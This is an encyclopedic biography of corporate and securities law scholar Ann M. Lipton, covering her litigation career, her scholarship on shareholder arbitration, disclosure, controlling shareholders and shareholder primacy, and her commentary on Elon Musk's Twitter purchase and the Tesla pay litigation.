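# Ann M. Lipton: legal career, corporate law scholarship and commentary on AI companies

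## Legal training and litigation for investors, 1995 to 2013

Ann M. Lipton is an American scholar of corporate and securities law, which cover how companies are governed and what they must disclose to investors. She has held the Laurence W. DeMuth Chair of Business Law at the University of Colorado since August 2025. Before she began teaching full time in 2013, she practiced law in New York for more than ten years, mostly representing investors who were suing companies. She also writes for the Business Law Prof Blog, and reporters often quote her on Elon Musk's companies and, since November 2023, on OpenAI.

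### Education and clerkships

Lipton earned her first degree, in communication and psychology, from Stanford in 1995. In the University of Colorado Law School interview *Getting to Know Professor Ann Lipton*, she says a college class on mass communication led her to law. The reading included *Make No Law*, Anthony Lewis's book about the Supreme Court case that made it much harder for public officials to win libel suits against the press. Lipton says the book taught her to see law "as a vehicle for social change", and she then took undergraduate law classes.

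Lipton graduated magna cum laude from Harvard Law School in 2000. Her current CV lists a prize for second-year grades, the best brief in the first-year moot court (a competition in arguing mock appeals), a place on a committee of the *Harvard Law Review*, research for professors Laurence Tribe and Daniel Meltzer, and work for a prison legal aid project.

Lipton then clerked for Edward Becker, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, from August 2000 to July 2001, and for Justice David Souter at the Supreme Court until July 2002. Law clerks spend a year or so helping a judge research cases and draft opinions, and the posts are hard to get, especially at the Supreme Court.

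### Three law firms and a regulator

In October 2002 Lipton joined Milberg Weiss Bershad & Schulman in New York, where she stayed until March 2006. From April to November 2006 she worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets. She conducted discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. She also drafted summary judgment papers, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial because no important facts are in dispute. She then returned to private practice, working at Bernstein Liebhard from December 2006 to April 2009 and at Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann until May 2013.

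The law school describes her practice as "plaintiff-side", meaning that she represented those bringing the suits. Such firms usually charge clients nothing up front and take a share of whatever they recover. A staff announcement, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *BLB&G Announces New Partners and Senior Counsel for 2008* (2008), shows some of the firm's work a year before Lipton arrived. The firm's lawyers were bringing securities fraud cases, challenges to mergers, and suits over the backdating of stock options, in which a company pretends it granted an executive's options on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, to make them worth more.

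Lipton describes her role as securities and corporate litigation, at trial and on appeal. The Murphy Institute's *Ann Lipton*, a biography from her years at Tulane, adds that she handled class actions involving some of the world's largest companies. Law360's *Ann M. Lipton (New York, NY)*, a docket index, lists five cases under her name at Bernstein Litowitz, including a securities suit and two fraud suits against a bank. The listings show the type of work she did but not how much of any one case she handled.

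At both of the later firms she also drafted amicus briefs and worked on amicus efforts in the Supreme Court. An amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", is an outsider to a case who files a brief because the ruling will affect other people. At Bernstein Litowitz she coordinated these efforts, a job that typically involves finding suitable outsiders and making sure their briefs don't all make the same point.

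One such brief dates from her time at the firm, though her name does not appear in the firm's notice or on the court's docket. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann reported in *BLB&G Files Amicus Brief with Supreme Court* (2010) that it had filed the brief jointly for European institutional investors with more than $1.8 trillion in assets. The question was whether foreigners who had bought a foreign company's shares on a foreign exchange could sue for fraud in the United States. The investors wanted the Court to allow such suits when a material part of the fraud had taken place there. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 08-1191*, two other groups of investors filed briefs on the same day, and Britain and France filed a month later, after the defendant bank. The investors lost in June 2010, and none of the eight participating justices dissented from the result.

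### From a misstatement to a settlement

A securities class action is a lawsuit brought on behalf of a group of investors who say they lost money because of a company's false statements or omissions.

Suppose a drug maker falsely announces that its new medicine has passed a safety trial. The shares trade at $50, but investors would have paid only $40 had they known the truth. Someone who buys 200 shares therefore pays $10,000 for stock worth $8,000. Six months later the company admits the medicine failed, and the price drops from $50 to $38. A fall in the whole market that day caused $2 of the $12 drop, so the investor can claim only the $10 a share caused by the false statement, or $2,000. A second investor who bought at $50 and sold at $50 before the admission has no claim, because she recovered her $10 overpayment when she sold.

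Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000 from a drug company. But if investors together bought 5 million shares at the inflated price and still held them on the day of the admission, they lost $50 million, and a law firm can afford to represent them all in one case.

After a law firm files the first complaint, investors have a short time to ask the judge to appoint them lead plaintiff, who directs the case for the rest. Since 1995 federal law has favoured the investor with the largest loss, often a pension fund. The same statute, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, also raised the standard for the complaint. Investors must set out which statements were false and why, with facts that strongly suggest the defendants knew this or were reckless. They must usually do so before discovery gives them access to the company's internal documents. They must also connect the false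 statements to their loss. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Lentell et al v Merrill Lynch Co Inc et al* summarises a 2005 decision in which the federal appeals court in New York required investors to show that connection at the outset.

The company then asks the judge to dismiss the case, and many cases end there. Bad news and a falling share price are not enough to establish fraud. In 2011, Agnico-Eagle Mines disclosed that weak volcanic rock at its Goldex mine had given way and that it would write off $260 million. Its shares fell more than 18 percent, according to Levi & Korsinsky, a law firm that was advertising for investors with losses. The lead plaintiff, the pension fund Första AP-fonden, alleged that the company and two of its executives had first concealed the geological risks and later played them down. A federal judge dismissed the suit in January 2013, and the Second Circuit upheld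 the dismissal in *In re Agnico-Eagle Mines Ltd. Securities Litigation* (2013).

If the complaint survives, the investors ask the judge to certify the class, which lets the lead plaintiff act for everyone in it. Fraud victims must ordinarily prove that they relied on the lie, but most shareholders have never read the statement in question. If each had to prove reliance separately, there could be no class action. Public Citizen's *Amgen, Inc. v. Connecticut Retirement Plans* explains that in an efficient market, such as a major stock exchange, judges may therefore presume that all investors relied on material false statements. The reasoning is that the price every buyer pays already reflects the lie. Companies can try to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the statement never moved the share price.

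Discovery comes next, then perhaps summary judgment and, very rarely, a trial. Almost all of these cases end in dismissal or settlement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2012 Year-End Securities Litigation Update* (2013). In a settlement, the company or its insurer pays a fixed sum, the judge checks that the deal is fair, and investors send in claims. Say the drug maker settles for $6 million and the lawyers receive a quarter. That leaves $4.5 million for 5 million shares, or 90 cents each, so the investor who lost $2,000 gets $180. At trial, a jury could have awarded the full $10 a share or nothing.

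People disagree about whether this system is worth having. Companies had hoped that the 1995 act would end meritless suits by professional plaintiffs who lent their names to one case after another. A deeper objection is that a company's current shareholders bear the cost of a settlement, so one group of investors compensates another while the lawyers take a cut. Defenders reply that the SEC cannot pursue every fraud and that the threat of private suits keeps executives more honest. Lipton spent most of her years in practice representing investors.

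### The Lehman Brothers brief

Lipton and her Bernstein Litowitz colleague David R. Stickney are named on the cover of NASCAT's *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Association of Shareholder and Consumer Attorneys* (2011). NASCAT, an association of law firms that represent investors, filed the brief in September 2011 with the federal appeals court in New York, in litigation over the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had collapsed in 2008.

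The dispute was about mortgage-backed bonds, which pay investors out of the repayments on bundles of home loans. Investors had sued over ninety-four offerings, but the plaintiffs named in the complaint had not bought bonds in all of them. The trial judge dismissed the claims over bonds they had not bought, holding that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Other pension funds then tried to join the case to revive those claims. The judge ruled that they were too late because the statute of repose, an absolute deadline for suing, had passed.

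NASCAT argued that the judge had merged two questions that belong at different stages. The Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In NASCAT's view, a named plaintiff has to show this only for her own claim, and at least one named plaintiff must be able to show it for each defendant. The judge should decide at class certification whether she may also represent people with similar claims, based on whether her claims are typical of theirs and whether she would protect their interests. The brief lists many examples, including employees who represented colleagues with different jobs and a 1998 case in which an appeals court let a member of one benefit plan seek to represent members of other plans that the same company administered.

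A lot of money depended on this dispute over timing. Under a 1974 Supreme Court decision, a pending class action can pause the filing deadline for investors who are waiting to see whether the judge will certify the class. If the judge removes their claims at the start, the deadline may already have passed while they relied on someone else's suit.

NASCAT went too far in calling its rule "well-settled", because earlier in 2011 the federal appeals court in Boston had ruled against investors on much the same question in another mortgage-bond case. A reasonable argument for the court's position is that each offering has its own documents, so a false statement in one set does no harm to someone who bought from another. NASCAT's members also had a business interest in large classes. Lipton returned to the deadline in May 2017, when she published an article on a Supreme Court case about statutes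 of repose. The following month the Court held that a pending class action does not extend the statute of repose at issue in the Lehman litigation.

### Suits over directors' duties, and why Delaware matters

Suppose the drug maker in the invented case had not lied to people buying its shares, but its directors had agreed to buy a warehouse worth $20 million from the chief executive for $30 million. This would be a breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty of those who run a company to act with care and loyalty for it and its owners, and not for themselves.

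The company has lost $10 million, so the claim belongs to the company. The directors are unlikely to sue themselves, so the law sometimes lets a shareholder sue in the company's name, in what is called a derivative suit. If it succeeds, the $10 million goes back to the company, and the shareholder gains only through the value of her shares. She must normally first ask the board to bring the claim or show that the board is too compromised to judge it fairly. In a merger, shareholders can often sue directly. If disloyal directors sell the company for $45 a share when another buyer would have paid $50, the shareholders themselves lose $5 a share and can sue as a class.

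The same corporate disaster can lead to both kinds of case, with different results. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008, investors brought a securities class action and a derivative suit. In January 2011, Judge Robert Sweet issued a single 398-page opinion that let the class action go ahead and dismissed the derivative suit, according to The D&O Diary.

Securities fraud suits mostly rest on federal law, which is the same across the country. Fiduciary duties come from state law, and American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever it operates. A company can choose that state, and most of the largest have chosen Delaware. The Delaware Court of Chancery therefore hears most major disputes about the internal affairs of large American companies. It has no juries, and its judges specialise in business cases and explain their decisions in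 long written opinions. After more than a century of these opinions, lawyers can often predict how a new dispute will be decided, which is a large part of why companies incorporate in Delaware. Lipton's 2019 CV lists admission to the New York bar and several federal courts, but not to the Delaware bar.

The right to bring either kind of suit belongs to shareholders. An employee who loses her job because of the warehouse deal has no claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and neither does a patient who pays more for the medicine. This fits shareholder primacy, the view that a corporation should be run first for its shareholders' benefit. After Lipton left practice for teaching in 2013, one of her main subjects became how far the law requires this and whether it should.

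In the Colorado interview, Lipton says she often uses cases she worked on as examples in class. She shows students the documents the court had before it and describes what each side argued, so that they can see how "a single set of facts can be interpreted in many different ways".

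## Teaching and research at Duke, Tulane and Colorado since 2013

Lipton started at Duke in July 2013 as a visiting assistant professor, a temporary post that gives practising lawyers time to write and compete for a permanent job. She taught securities litigation and co-taught a course on legal responses to the financial crisis with Tanya Marsh of Wake Forest. She had taught once before, as a part-time legal writing instructor at Cardozo School of Law in New York in 2003 and 2004.

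She moved to Tulane in July 2015 and stayed for ten years, with a joint appointment at the university's Murphy Institute, a centre for political economy, ethics and public policy. She received a named professorship in business law in 2016, according to Tulane's online biography. In July 2021 she received tenure and became associate dean for faculty research, and in July 2024 she became a full professor. She taught mergers and acquisitions at the University of Chicago as a visitor in the autumn of 2023. In August 2025 she moved to Colorado, where she teaches mergers and acquisitions, securities regulation and business associations.

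Lipton has also been an author of the law school textbook *Securities Regulation: Cases and Materials*, a collection of edited judgments and notes, since its ninth edition in 2019. Her CV lists James Cox, Donald Langevoort and Patrick Corrigan as her co-authors. In 2021 Tulane gave her its Felix Frankfurter Award for Distinguished Teaching, which she calls her proudest accomplishment.

Her research has focused fairly consistently on power in corporate law. "This is about power," she said of a conference she organised in 2017, according to Tulane Law School's *Lipton keeps building influence in corporate law scholarship*. The law allows corporations to amass wealth, and she wanted to know "who gets to control how that wealth is deployed".

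### Arbitration and shareholders' consent

In arbitration, the two sides take their dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court, usually in private, and judges rarely review the result. Many companies put arbitration clauses in their contracts with customers and employees, often with a ban on class actions. Some scholars and business groups have long wanted to put the same clause in a company's charter (its founding document) or bylaws (the rules for running it), where it would bind every shareholder. The investor who lost $2,000 on the invented drug maker's shares would then have to bring her claim alone, and doing so would probably cost her more than she could win.

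Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, judges must enforce arbitration clauses in contracts, and states may not pass laws hostile to them. So if a corporate charter counts as a contract under the Act, Delaware cannot forbid an arbitration clause in it. Judges often call charters and bylaws contracts among shareholders. When Lipton wrote *Manufactured Consent* (2016), two courts had recently enforced an arbitration bylaw at a Maryland real estate trust on that reasoning.

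Lipton argues that these documents are not contracts in the sense the Act requires. Contract law assumes that each party knows enough to protect its own interests, whereas corporate law assumes that the scattered shareholders of a public company do not. That is why directors run the business for them under fiduciary duties. Directors must act consistently with those duties when they adopt an arbitration bylaw or invoke one against a shareholder who sues, and the Act contains no test for whether they have done so.

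In a 2015 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she adds that the Act covers only disputes "arising out of" the contract that contains the clause. A charter deals with a company's internal affairs, such as voting rights and directors' duties, so a clause in it can't cover a fraud claim by someone who bought shares, which is about a sale. She also thinks arbitration is the wrong forum for internal disputes. It is attractive because it is fast, informal and private, but a ruling on directors' powers affects every shareholder, including those who take no part in the arbitration. She proposes that judges not read the Act as overriding state law on the arbitration of governance disputes.

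The difficulty is that judges have long called charters contracts and may not want to stop. Mohsen Manesh and Joseph Grundfest accept the contract label in *The Corporate Contract and Shareholder Arbitration* (2023) and say that their analysis "starkly departs from prior scholarship". They argue that the state is a party to the contract. In a 2022 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they wrote that no provision in a Delaware charter is valid without Delaware's assent, which they argue the state has withheld for arbitration.

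Manesh and Grundfest's argument is probably easier to win with, since judges could accept it without taking back anything they have said. But it protects shareholders only as long as their company's state objects to arbitration, whereas Lipton's point about fraud claims would still apply if another state consented.

The dispute became much more practical in September 2025. A company must file a registration statement with the SEC before selling shares to the public, and it normally asks the agency to declare the statement effective on a chosen day. The SEC could refuse that request, which gave it leverage over companies with arbitration clauses. The private equity firm Carlyle dropped its clause before going public, and the agency's comments led other companies to do the same, according to Mondaq's *SEC Changes Course on Mandatory Issuer-Investor Arbitration Clauses*. On September 17, the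 commissioners voted 3–1 to stop treating such clauses as a reason to refuse, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025).

In *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025), the SEC reasoned that the Supreme Court enforces arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and that the securities statutes contain no such instruction. The SEC relied on a 2013 antitrust case in which the Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a claimant acting alone would have spent more than it could recover. It acknowledged that arbitration clauses could deter or prevent some investors from suing.

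But the SEC declined to decide whether any particular clause is a valid agreement, the question Lipton had written about. It also noted that a recent Delaware amendment may prohibit the clauses. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* says the amendment effectively rules them out, and also predicts litigation over the SEC's reading of federal law. Reuters quoted Lipton in its story on the vote that day, and Bloomberg Law quoted her five days later in a story about investors' lawyers attacking the decision. If her 2016 argument is right, the policy change should matter less than it appears to, because a clause about securities fraud doesn't belong in a charter, whatever the SEC permits.

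### Disclosure to investors and to everyone else

Lipton's next large article, *Reviving Reliance* (2017), was about what investors can do when a company misleads them about how it is run. Federal disclosure rules originally existed to help investors price shares. By 2017, she wrote, institutions such as pension and mutual funds held about two-thirds of publicly traded stock, and regulators had begun requiring information that would help investors vote and monitor managers. The main tool for enforcing the disclosure rules was still section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, an antifraud provision concerned with buying and selling securities.

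Suppose a company publishes a strict code of ethics while its executives pay kickbacks. A pension fund reads the code and votes to keep the directors. When the scheme comes out and the fund sues, the judge may well call the code "puffery", or talk too vague for an investor to take seriously. Even if the fund gets past that, it can recover only what it overpaid for its shares, and nothing for losing the chance to replace the directors before the damage grew.

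Lipton traces the problem to the presumption of reliance that makes securities class actions possible. Without individual proof of reliance, judges struggle to tell deception from ordinary bad management, and they have compensated with doctrines that block claims about governance. She proposes keeping the presumption for claims about price but applying more generous rules on puffery and loss to investors who actually relied on a statement.

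She admits this is a partial fix, because a fund that tracks an index buys a company's shares regardless of its code of ethics, and she also sketches a separate right to sue over governance disclosures. Claims based on actual reliance can rarely be brought as class actions, so mainly institutions large enough to sue alone would benefit.

On March 27, 2017, just as Lipton finished her paper, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on a closely related question. In *Leidos v. Indiana Public Retirement System*, a public pension fund had sued a government contractor over a kickback scheme. The issue was whether investors can sue when a company's reports omit something that SEC rules require. Tulane Law School noted that Lipton was ready to present a paper on the subject at her own conference five days later. The parties settled before argument, so the Court never ruled on the case. In 2024, in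 a different case, it unanimously held that a pure omission does not support a claim under the SEC's rule against misleading statements.

In *Reviving Reliance*, Lipton hoped that better-equipped investors would restrain corporate misconduct for everyone's benefit. Three years later, in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), she doubted that investors could represent the public at all. Only the securities laws make companies publish a general account of their business. The account is written for investors, but regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long depended on it too.

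Lipton thinks this arrangement is breaking down for two reasons. First, Congress and the SEC have made it easier to raise large sums privately, so a company can become enormous without having to publish these reports. Second, the reports that do exist help investors press managers for profit, while workers and customers have no comparable way to push back. In a later conference paper, Lipton adds that people who want social information from companies have to present it as relevant to profits, which can distort the information they get.

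Her remedy is a disclosure system designed for people other than investors. She shows that reformers proposed general corporate disclosure in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s, and that both times lawmakers redirected it towards investors, expecting them to act as a proxy for society. *Corporate Practice Commentator*, a journal that reprints legal scholarship, named the article one of the ten best of 2020 in its field.

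Others have sought the same end through existing law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stakeholder Capitalism as ESG-Constrained Shareholder Capitalism* (2022), which is not a reply to Lipton, recommends requiring companies to report environmental, social and governance (ESG) information under the securities laws, as the "least radical" repair available. This would avoid building a new system. But the post also warns that companies might respond to carbon reporting by selling their dirtiest assets to private owners, which is the gap that worries Lipton.

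It is harder to decide what her proposal should require companies to disclose. Investors mostly want financial information, but employees, neighbours and customers want other information, and each extra item costs money to collect. Lipton cites the European Union as a place that was developing disclosure for a wider audience, but in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt most of the companies they had originally meant to cover, largely because of the cost.

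### Who counts as being in control

A controlling shareholder is a person or firm with enough votes or influence to direct a company's decisions. Anyone with more than half the votes qualifies, but below that, judges have had to ask whether the shareholder dominates the company in practice. In the standard example, *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc* (from an open legal textbook on H2O), a court held that the French company Alcatel controlled Lynch with 43 percent of its shares because it had bullied the directors into acting against their own judgment.

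In *The Three Faces of Control* (2022), Lipton argues that decisions on these smaller holdings are inconsistent because judges use the single concept of control for several purposes. A shareholder with control owes fiduciary duties, which ordinary shareholders don't. Control also changes what a company must do for a conflicted deal to survive review in court. Approval by independent directors or the other shareholders was often enough for a deal with a conflicted director, but a deal with a controller needed more protection. Without it, the deal faced entire fairness, Delaware's strictest test, under which a court decides whether both the process and the price were fair. When a transaction involves a sale of control, shareholders may also be able to sue directly, without the hurdles of a derivative suit.

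Lipton argues that judges should ask what purpose the "controller" label serves in each case, so the same person could be a controller for one purpose and not for another. For example, directors might be afraid to cross a founder who holds 25 percent of the votes. Their fear is a good reason to distrust their approval if she sells the company a building she owns, but it doesn't necessarily mean that someone who later buys her shares acquires control of the company.

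Lipton had already noticed how much the legal consequences influence the definition of a controlling shareholder. Under the 2015 case *Corwin*, a judge will generally defer to a merger that informed, independent shareholders have approved, unless a controlling shareholder stood on both sides. A judge who suspects a bad deal therefore has a reason to find that one exists. *Minority Controllers* (2020), on the DealLawyers.com Blog, quotes Lipton on a deal involving the investment firm CD&R. If the judge, J. Travis Laster, had no other way to scrutinize the transaction, she said, "Of course Laster was going to conclude that CD&R was a controller."

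In *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, Stephen Bainbridge objects that Delaware judges have become reflexively suspicious and have stretched the definition of a controlling shareholder too far. He writes that the trend, taken to its extreme, could make someone who owns no stock a controller. He had some evidence that the courts were changing direction. In 2024 the Court of Chancery held that Elon Musk controlled Tesla with 21.9 percent of the votes, and *Control and Its Discontents* (2025) quotes the court's acknowledgement that no Delaware court had done so before.

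Lipton and Bainbridge disagree less than it may seem, since her approach would sometimes narrow the label. The real drawback of her approach is that it is less predictable, because a large investor would have to work out several tests in advance instead of one. Delaware's legislature chose predictability in 2025. It wrote a formal definition of "controlling stockholder" into the statute after critics attacked the more flexible approach as novel, according to *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025). A holder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as controlling only if it has at least a third of the votes and managerial power.

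### Twitter, shareholder primacy and current work

*Every Billionaire Is a Policy Failure* (2024) is about Musk's purchase of Twitter. Lipton gave a keynote under that title in November 2022, within weeks of the sale. The draft is 107 pages long, and instead of an abstract, Lipton posted a picture of Twitter's bird logo edited into a Monty Python scene. Readers have downloaded the paper about 6,500 times from the research site SSRN, compared with about 860 times for *Manufactured Consent*, her work on arbitration.

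The article treats the takeover as a problem of corporate governance, social responsibility and merger law. Shareholders in a cash sale give up their stake for money, while employees and users have to deal with the new owner. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Anna Toniolo studied the same sale in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* and concluded that Twitter's leaders protected the shareholders' interests and their own and chose to disregard everyone else's. A believer in shareholder primacy could reply that directors should get shareholders the best price and leave the protection of employees to employment law.

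Most of the published objections are to the slogan in the title. Reason's *Should Paul McCartney and Other Billionaires Be 'Abolished'?* traces the slogan to the Twitter name of an adviser to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In Project Syndicate's *In Defense of Billionaires*, Michael Strain says such attacks on the very rich rest on mistaken ideas about inequality. He is writing about taxes and incomes, and doesn't address what a board owes employees when it sells a company.

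In *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, Lipton (2025) asks why anyone accepted that answer about employment law. After the Second World War, she writes, Americans broadly trusted managers to run large companies for the community. The business scandals of the 1960s and 1970s damaged that trust, and shareholder primacy replaced it. Profit gave managers a goal that outsiders could measure, while markets and regulators were supposed to make it expensive to mistreat workers or pollute. The theory suited Delaware, which has 0.3 percent of the country's population and needed a way to write corporate law for everyone else without seeming to make social policy.

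For this to work, the public has to see that someone is restraining managers. Lipton suspects that much of what passes for good governance, such as independent directors, exists partly for show, since the evidence that it raises shareholders' returns is ambiguous. She adds in a footnote that she is "perhaps overstating" this, because a standard that helps enough companies may be worth applying to all of them. She also discusses a study that found governance at Nevada companies got worse after the state weakened shareholder primacy in 2017, but she fairly questions the finding because the 2017 changes were mostly rewording.

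Her best evidence comes from cases about legal compliance. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law, a duty known as *Caremark* after a 1996 case. The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in 2019, and many more suits have survived since. But breaking the law can be profitable. In one suit, shareholders said that a drug company's illegal marketing had helped raise its revenue from $81 million to $251 million. In July 2025 a Delaware judge wrote that the idea of compensating the company for this "defies common sense". Lipton thinks that holding trials on whether a crime was profitable would not distance judges any further from politics.

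The duty can also make Delaware a second regulator. Shareholders of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen sued its leaders over the opioid crisis. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because a West Virginia court had found that the company substantially complied with federal law. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed in 2023, holding that the lower court could not simply adopt another court's findings. Lipton thinks the ruling is probably correct as a matter of evidence, but it means that judges in a small state may have to decide whether a national company broke federal drug rules. Shareholder primacy was meant to keep contested questions of this kind away from them.

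Lipton ends the article by suggesting that if states stop disciplining managers, the public may demand tougher federal regulation, or managers may have become so powerful that they no longer need public approval. Brett McDonnell, who reviewed the article favourably for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, called this "not a conclusive ending". The article offers no replacement for the system it criticises. Lipton took the subject further in November 2025 with a lecture on "Corporate Governance Authoritarianism". Boston University School of Law's announcement, *Inaugural Tamar Frankel Lecture featuring Ann Lipton* (2025), describes a possible return of all-powerful moguls who answer to neither investors nor the public.

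In an interview that University of Colorado Law School published before she arrived, Lipton said she was also researching whether securities law, especially the rules for mutual funds and private equity funds, "inadvertently" encourages investors to seek out companies with "antisocial business models". This could happen because fund managers have a legal duty to clients who want returns, and a company that leaves its neighbours to deal with its pollution may earn more than one that cleans up.

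## The Business Law Prof Blog and the disputes over Elon Musk

The Business Law Prof Blog is a group blog where law professors write about corporate and securities law. Lipton was already posting there regularly around the time she joined Tulane in 2015, according to The Murphy Institute. The blog was still running in late November 2026, when CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a new post.

In a typical post, Lipton takes a recent court decision or bill, explains the rule behind it and works out what each side can do next. She jokes, thinks aloud and adds a correction if she has second thoughts. Since 2022 many of the posts have been about Elon Musk.

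### The Twitter takeover

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. In July he tried to back out, and Twitter sued him in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The company asked for specific performance, a court order requiring him to complete the purchase instead of paying damages for breaking the contract.

Tulane Law School's *Prof. Lipton to lead faculty research at Tulane Law*, from 2021, names several national outlets that had quoted Lipton in the previous month. Reporters contacted her far more often during the Twitter dispute. The selected media list on her CV has six entries for all of 2021 and seven for July 8 to 11, 2022, when Musk announced that he was pulling out of the deal. Those seven include the *New York Times*, NPR, the BBC and CNN.

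Judging by the headlines, one reporter wanted an explanation of the "poison pill", a defence that makes it ruinously expensive for a bidder to buy more than a set share of a company. Another story was about Musk's failure to disclose his first Twitter shares on time, which let him keep buying before the news pushed up the price. A *Politico* story was about why judges might be reluctant to force him to complete the purchase.

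Musk gave in before the trial and bought Twitter in October at the original price. That autumn Lipton and Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, published "Twitter v. Musk: Reflections on the 'Trial of the Century' That Wasn't", an essay in a Delaware lawyers' magazine. She also discussed the lessons of the case on the Boardroom Governance podcast, and her article "Every Billionaire Is a Policy Failure" grew out of the sale.

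### The Tesla pay ruling in "The Bill Comes Due"

Tesla's board approved a new pay plan for Musk in January 2018. It gave him stock options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price. The options came in twelve instalments, each covering 1 percent of Tesla's shares. Musk earned an instalment only if Tesla reached both a market value target and a target for revenue or adjusted profit. The market value targets started at $100 billion and rose in steps of $50 billion to $650 billion, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025).

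By January 2023 Musk had earned all twelve, which gave him about 304 million options to buy shares at $23.33 each. With the shares at $191, he could make roughly $168 on each, or $51 billion in total. Business Law Today's *Del. Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Musk’s $55.8B Tesla Compensation Plan* says the plan was more than 33 times as large as the next largest plan the parties could find, which was Musk's previous one.

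Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, sued over Musk's pay plan in 2018. On January 30, 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, held that the plan was unfair to Tesla and cancelled it. Within days, Lipton explained the decision in *The Bill Comes Due*.

She starts with the ordinary rule that directors decide what to pay a chief executive, and judges don't second-guess the amount, just as they don't second-guess where a company builds a factory. That changes if the people making the decision have a financial interest in it. Even then, a judge will usually defer if independent directors, or shareholders with no stake in the deal, approved it.

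A controlling shareholder is harder to refuse. Directors may owe him their seats, and other shareholders may worry about what he will do if they vote against him. At the time of the ruling, Delaware therefore required approval from both groups before a judge would defer.

Suppose a founder with 60 percent of the votes in the invented drug maker sells it a warehouse for $30 million. If independent directors and the other shareholders both approve, and the founder accepted those conditions before anyone discussed the price, the court leaves the deal alone. If only one group properly approves, a judge examines the deal, and the shareholder who sues must prove it was unfair. If neither does, the founder must prove it was fair.

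In the last two cases, the judge applies the entire fairness test. The judge looks at who proposed the deal, who set the timetable and how hard the company's side bargained, then compares what the company gave up with what it received.

McCormick treated Musk as a controlling shareholder, at least for the purpose of setting his own pay, because of his 21.9 percent of the votes, his close ties to the directors and his standing as a "superstar CEO." She then rejected both the board's and the shareholders' approval of the plan. Musk had proposed the plan and controlled the timetable, and she found no evidence that the board had bargained with him over its size. Outside shareholders had backed it with 73 percent of the votes cast, but Tesla had described the pay committee's directors to them as independent and had not explained how the plan came about.

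So Musk and the directors had to prove that the plan was fair. They could point to an enormous rise in Tesla's value. McCormick accepted that, but asked whether Tesla had needed to pay so much to get it. Musk had no intention of leaving, and he owned 21.9 percent of the company, so every $50 billion added to its value already made him about $11 billion richer. The board's one real worry was that his other businesses distracted him, but the plan didn't require him to spend more time on Tesla. Lipton adds that the plan helped him buy Twitter, "another massive distraction".

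### Lipton's doubts and her forecast

Lipton thought McCormick had said in the ruling what most observers already knew, that Tesla's board exercised no oversight over Musk. But Lipton wasn't sure McCormick was right about everything.

Lipton wondered whether the shareholders had really been misled. "Surely no one thought this was an arm's length negotiation?" she wrote. An internal document showed that ISS, a firm that advises big investors on how to vote, considered the board weak.

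She also took seriously the idea that the plan had worked. One director testified that it was meant to give Musk "dopamine hits". Lipton thought this was not a bad description, and that perhaps someone with Musk's psychology tries hardest when he has an outrageous target, however many shares he owns. Tesla's investors also seemed to like the casual way he ran the company, because it pleased his fans and raised the share price. This raised the question of whether directors should aim for a higher share price or a more valuable business, which she did not answer.

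Her most technical doubt was about the definition of control, the subject of her article "The Three Faces of Control". In an earlier case about Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, the Delaware Supreme Court had hinted that judges should look only at a shareholder's power to elect directors and to approve or block deals. McCormick had looked at Musk's influence as a whole, an approach that Lipton thought might not survive an appeal.

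Still, she didn't think winning on any one of these points would be enough. For a complete win, she wrote, Musk would have to show that he was not a controller or that one approval was sufficient. He would also have to get the shareholder vote upheld and defeat several complaints about it that McCormick had not ruled on. She called this "a tough lift for Musk." In a later addition, she noted that the higher court could reconsider whether the price was fair, and called this one of his best arguments.

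In June 2024 Tesla put Musk's cancelled plan to a second shareholder vote, with McCormick's opinion attached, and holders of most of the disinterested shares approved it. McCormick refused to change her ruling. She held that the defendants could not raise the new vote after losing at trial, that a shareholder vote alone could not validate a deal with a controlling shareholder, and that Tesla had misled its shareholders again. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the whole plan.

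The justices agreed that McCormick had chosen the wrong remedy. Rescission puts each side back where it started, and nobody could give Musk back the six years he had spent meeting the targets. McCormick had answered that his existing shares had risen in value by tens of billions of dollars. The justices held that this was no substitute, because he already owned those shares before he agreed to the plan. They also held that the defendants did not have to show that rescission was impossible. Tornetta had dropped his request for a plan closer to what comparable executives earned. He received $1 in damages, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission of Elon Musk’s 2018*.

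Lipton's forecast was wrong about the result. She had considered how Musk could overturn the finding that he had breached his duties, but not that he might keep the money without overturning it. Her analysis of the breach remains untested, since the court said only that the justices had "varying views" on it. She was more accurate about the politics. She had written that the court could not be seen to capitulate to Musk and would need a fairly solid basis to reverse, and the court found that basis in a narrow ruling on the remedy.

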